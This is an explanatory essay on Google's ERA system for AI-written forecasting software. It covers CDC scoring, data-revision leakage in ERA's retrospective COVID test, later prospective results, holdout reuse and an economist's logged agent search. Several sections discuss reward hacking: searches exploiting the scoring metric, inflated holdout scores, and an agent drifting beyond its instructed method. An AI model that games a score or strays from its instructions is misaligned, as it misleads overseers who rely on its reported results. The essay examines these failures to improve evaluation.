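*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system. ERA works on any task where a computer can score each attempt. The user supplies the data, the scoring method and a description of the task. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it, scores it and adds it to a tree. ERA then picks a program from the tree, gives the language model its code and score, and asks for a better version, which becomes a new branch.

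To decide which program *u* to develop next, ERA picks the one with the highest value of

rank score(*u*) + *c* × (1/*N*) × √*T* / (1 + *V*(*u*)).

The rank score is higher for programs that forecast better. *N* is the number of programs in the tree, *V*(*u*) counts program *u* and all its descendants, and *T* is the sum of *V*(*u*) over all programs in the tree. The constant *c*, set at 1, controls how much the search explores. The second term is larger for programs with few descendants, so ERA can return to a less explored version when the leading one stops improving.

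For COVID-19, each search covered 2,000 programs. The researchers also gave ERA short descriptions of eight methods that other forecasting teams used, and later had it combine the methods in pairs.

To test whether the tree search helped, the researchers compared it with asking a language model for 1,000 separate programs and keeping the best. On a flu-forecasting task, the tree search scored better with all five language models they tested, though the gain ranged from almost nothing to about a fifth. Because these scores come from the data that guided the search, they show that the tree search is good at raising the score, but not whether it produces better forecasts.

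### How the CDC scores a forecast

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts from universities, companies and government teams through "hubs", one for each disease. For COVID-19, a team predicts hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. It gives each prediction as 23 quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number that the team thinks admissions have a 10% chance of falling below.

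The 23 quantiles form a median and 11 intervals around it. Suppose an interval runs from *l* to *u* and should miss the true value with probability α. Its score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines all 11 with the error of the median *m*. If *y* is the outcome,

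WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / 11.5.

Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 120 admissions, a team with an 80% interval of 80 to 140 scores 60 on that interval, while a team with an interval of 60 to 180 scores 120. If the outcome is 150, the first team misses by 10 admissions, gets a penalty of 10 points for each, and scores 160, while the second still scores 120. A narrow interval therefore improves a team's score only if it contains the outcome often enough, and a team does best on average by reporting the quantiles it believes.

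The CDC also combines the teams' flu forecasts into an ensemble, which ranked among the top forecasts every year, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. Many individual models do poorly. In 2021–22, only six of 23 beat a simple baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

### A forecast made with corrected data

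Google first tested ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, after most of it was over. ERA ran a new search for each forecasting period. It trained programs on data going back to August 2020, scored them on the most recent six weeks and used the best-scoring program to forecast the weeks that followed. The six-week window moved forward with each search but never included the weeks that search had to predict.

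Over the season, ERA's average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble. But Google used the admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers, so the teams forecasting during the season had worked from less complete and less accurate figures. A forecaster at the University of Virginia had warned about this problem in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), noting that models that looked strong on past data had failed in real time.

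Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much the corrections had helped. They obtained ERA's forecasts from Google and sorted them by how much the last figure available to the real teams was later revised. The table shows ERA's average score divided by the CDC ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

| Later change in the last available figure | ERA's score relative to the CDC ensemble's |
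|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures had barely changed. The nine largest corrections, out of 1,430 combinations of state and week, accounted for a fifth of its overall lead. In those nine cases, ERA averaged 88 and the CDC ensemble averaged 189, because the ensemble had started from a badly wrong number.

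Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of the improvement. The table doesn't quite prove this, since ERA still did about 6% better across all the cases in which the figure changed by up to 10%. When they sorted by the number of admissions instead of the percentage, the lead in cases with changes of up to 10 admissions was only 2%. Even those admissions figures had changed a little, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining lead was real. They acknowledge that matching the CDC ensemble would still be impressive.

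The rolling window could not prevent this problem because the hindsight was in the input data, not in the choice of model. Rerunning Google's code on Google's data would have given 26 again. Bracher and Funk needed the figures as they stood each week to find the error. Aygün and colleagues disclosed in their methods that they ignored the difference, but they also argued that ERA's lead was not a statistical artefact.

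*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It ranks a new flu model eighth of 43 in 2024–25 and the CDC ensemble 20th, but notes that only the new model used final figures. Forecasters working in real time have to predict corrections to early figures as well as the epidemic. Schienle (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, describes a German hub whose forecasts include a step for estimating these corrections.

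ERA's other headline result is that it produced 14 COVID-19 models better than the CDC ensemble. That comparison used forecasts from three weeks in April 2025, a short test for choosing among dozens of candidates. A referee pointed out in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the CDC ensemble beat Google's season-long model in those same weeks.

### Forecasts filed before the outcome

Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC in November 2025 and joined the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) soon afterwards, according to Google Research (2026). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's model among the contributors, so outsiders can confirm that it was forecasting publicly by then. Google had also changed the method to combine several of the programs ERA had written, instead of using only the best one.

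Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that this combination consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles for all three diseases, even RSV, for which there was little past data. Bracher and Funk, who had found the flaw in the earlier test, call the new results convincing and note that Google's model topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. The CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* in September 2026. Zahra Shamsi, one of the Google researchers, announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026) that ERA's model had come first for flu admissions.

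Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant to the project and a co-author of the paper. His involvement matters less because the forecasts and hospital admissions are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The evidence for RSV was weaker at first because in April 2026 it had no public leaderboard and Google relied on its own analysis.

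Luck is a more serious concern than bias. If 40 equally good models enter a hub, a model named in advance has a 1 in 40 chance of coming first. Doing well for three diseases is harder to explain by chance, although all three forecasts came from the same system in the same winter. Thousands of predictions for 52 places provide less information than the same number of independent predictions would, because an unexpected wave can spoil the forecasts for many states at once. Bracher and Funk warn that models' relative performance can change markedly over time.

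The test allowed Google to change its programs during the winter, whereas a developer would have to lock a cancer predictor before testing it. Each forecast was dated, so Google could have rewritten the programs every week without gaining hindsight. The results therefore support the whole procedure, including any changes people made along the way. They are weaker evidence for any single program, so an agency that wanted to rely on one would need to see that version tested.

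### A score that a search can exploit

An AI system that optimises a score may raise it without doing the job better, which researchers call reward hacking. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found they could prevent this by having ERA optimise its score on a logarithmic scale.

The ordinary WIS measures error in numbers of admissions, so the largest states dominate the average. A search could therefore produce a program that improves its average by refining its forecasts for California and neglecting Wyoming. The error in the median is 100 for a forecast of 1,100 in a state with 1,000 admissions, but only 10 for a forecast of 20 in a state with 10, although the second forecast is twice the true number. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is ln(1.1), or about 0.10, and the second is ln(2), or about 0.69.

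The logarithmic scale isn't better for every purpose. A planner who has to find beds for the whole country may care more about 100 unexpected patients in one state than 10 in another. Someone has to decide which errors matter before the search starts, because the search will favor forecasting methods that score better even if they make larger errors of a kind the score leaves out.

A Nature referee was also concerned that, in ERA's retrospective test, a program could score well when COVID-19 activity was low by predicting a low, constant number with a narrow interval. The referee asked to see the actual forecasts and, after looking at them, thought ERA's clearest advantage was that its intervals were narrower and still usually contained the outcome. That may reflect skill, but starting from corrected figures also lets a forecaster use narrower intervals without missing more outcomes.

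### Why the size of the search stops mattering

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 worthless models whose scores differ only by chance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best model will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the data used to choose it. Its expected score on fresh data is only average, because its high score was due to chance. With a million models, the best would score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the original data, and its expected score on fresh data would still be average.

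The same holds for a significance test. If the developer tests only the chosen model on fresh data, a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing at the 5% level, whether it was the best of ten or the best of a million. The result is therefore convincing even if the reviewer has no search log showing how many models the developer tried.

Searching can still be worthwhile, because it can find a good model even if luck inflates that model's score. Suppose the models' scores vary as much from true quality as from luck. The best of 1,000 models will then score about 4.6 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of the luck. About half of that lead reflects true quality, so the model should score around 2.3 units above average on fresh data. The difference between the two scores shows how much the first overstated the model's quality.

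### How a holdout wears out

When analysts can't wait for new data, they usually test models on a holdout instead. If they test many models on it and report the best result, the holdout no longer gives an unbiased estimate of that model's performance. An analyst can introduce more bias with fewer tests by using each result to choose the next step.

A hypothetical holdout contains 1,000 patients, half of whom responded to a drug. The analyst cannot see who responded, but can submit programs and learn what share of patients each classified correctly. The analyst submits 100 programs that classify patients at random. Most score within a few points of 50%, and the best scores about 54%.

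The analyst then reverses every program that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote on each patient. The combined program is right for about 60% of the holdout patients, more than six standard errors above chance. Because it consists entirely of random guesses, it would be right only half the time on new patients. An AI system that keeps whatever raises its score and builds on it can inflate its score in the same way, without anyone intending to cheat.

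*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual corrections for multiple testing do not solve this. Those corrections work when the analyst fixes the list of tests in advance, but here each test depends on the results of earlier ones. The paper's remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst can learn from each result.

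The analyst works freely on the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they are far apart, it reports that the model has overfitted and gives the holdout score only with random noise added. In the example, the random programs would score close to 50% on both sets, so the analyst would not learn which had done slightly better on the holdout.

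Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a version that gives only yes-or-no answers, treats the limit on overfitted models as the method's main restriction. An AI search that produces mostly overfitted models could reach that limit quickly.

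An agency using this method would have to keep the holdout itself or have someone other than the sponsor keep it. The guarantee for Thresholdout also assumes independent records. Records from separate patients may be independent, but daily deaths in one city or flu admissions in neighbouring states are not. The EMA's rule that a developer may use test data only once wastes more data but is much easier to explain and enforce.

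### Three searches and one failure

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used a logged search and held-out data that nobody touched until the end. The task was to combine 23 individual forecasts of euro area economic growth into one. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

The agent received written instructions and could edit one script. A separate program, which the agent was not allowed to change, scored each version on data up to 2016 and passed the script only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The setup recorded every attempt, including those that crashed. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, so the agent could not have found them in its files.

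Shin ran three searches. The table shows the typical forecast error of each winner, divided by the error of the simple average.

| Search | Versions tried | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three winners beat the simple average during the search, but only those from Runs 1 and 2 beat it on later data. Run 3's winner did worse than the average, although it had scored better than Run 1's during the search. Run 2's winner cut the error by 49% on the search data and by 19% on the later data. With only 36 quarters of later data, neither Run 1's nor Run 2's improvement over the average was statistically significant.

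Shin points out that the holdout may not have been completely unseen, because a language model could have learned about the post-2016 economy during training. Forecasts of events that have not yet happened avoid this problem. Choosing Run 2 because it did best on the later data would also mean that the holdout was no longer an independent test of it, although picking the best of three models exaggerates performance much less than picking the best of 228.

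The agent had instructions to improve one method and not to combine it with others, but the same instructions encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, the searches drifted towards different methods, which was visible in the log but not in the scores. An agency that had approved a search within one family of models would want to know this, even if the winning program forecast well. Martinson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in ERA by adding an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to use.

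### Where no later outcome can settle the matter

Researchers can check a flu forecast against hospital admissions within weeks. They can't check a drug's effect on an individual patient this way, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug over the same period. In the tirzepatide trial, for example, nobody can know what a participant on 15 mg would have weighed on placebo. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing randomised groups, and can test that estimate on new data by running another trial.

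Another trial as large as SURMOUNT-1 would be expensive. A sponsor that already plans two trials, as Lilly did, could search for an analysis on the first, fix it before the second is unblinded, and then apply it to the second. A sponsor with only one trial could search in half of the patients and test in the other half, but if the trial was designed for 80% power, the test would have only about 51%. It is usually better to prespecify the analysis and use all the patients to test it.

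Environmental agencies do receive new outcome data, since cities record deaths every day. But a model can predict deaths well and still be wrong about the effect of pollution. In the study of 90 US cities, changing the fitting method nearly halved the estimated effect of PM10. In a city with 100 deaths a day, the difference is only 0.2 deaths a day for a rise of 10 µg/m³, while chance moves the daily count by about 10. If an AI system scored models by how well they forecast deaths, a model with the wrong pollution effect could score almost as well as one with the right effect.

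Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising a predictive model from reasoning about causes. ERA's successful COVID-19 models mostly combined historical averages with recent trends. Such models can forecast next week's admissions, but they can't show how many admissions a vaccination campaign would prevent.

More data will not necessarily correct a mistake about cause. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a third, from 30% to 20% in severely ill patients and from 6% to 4% in mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients and 100 of 1,000 mildly ill ones. About 18% of patients who take the drug die, compared with 10% of those who do not. If the records do not show how ill each patient was, a model that links the drug to a higher risk of death will predict well, and will continue to do so with each new year of records as long as doctors prescribe in the same way.
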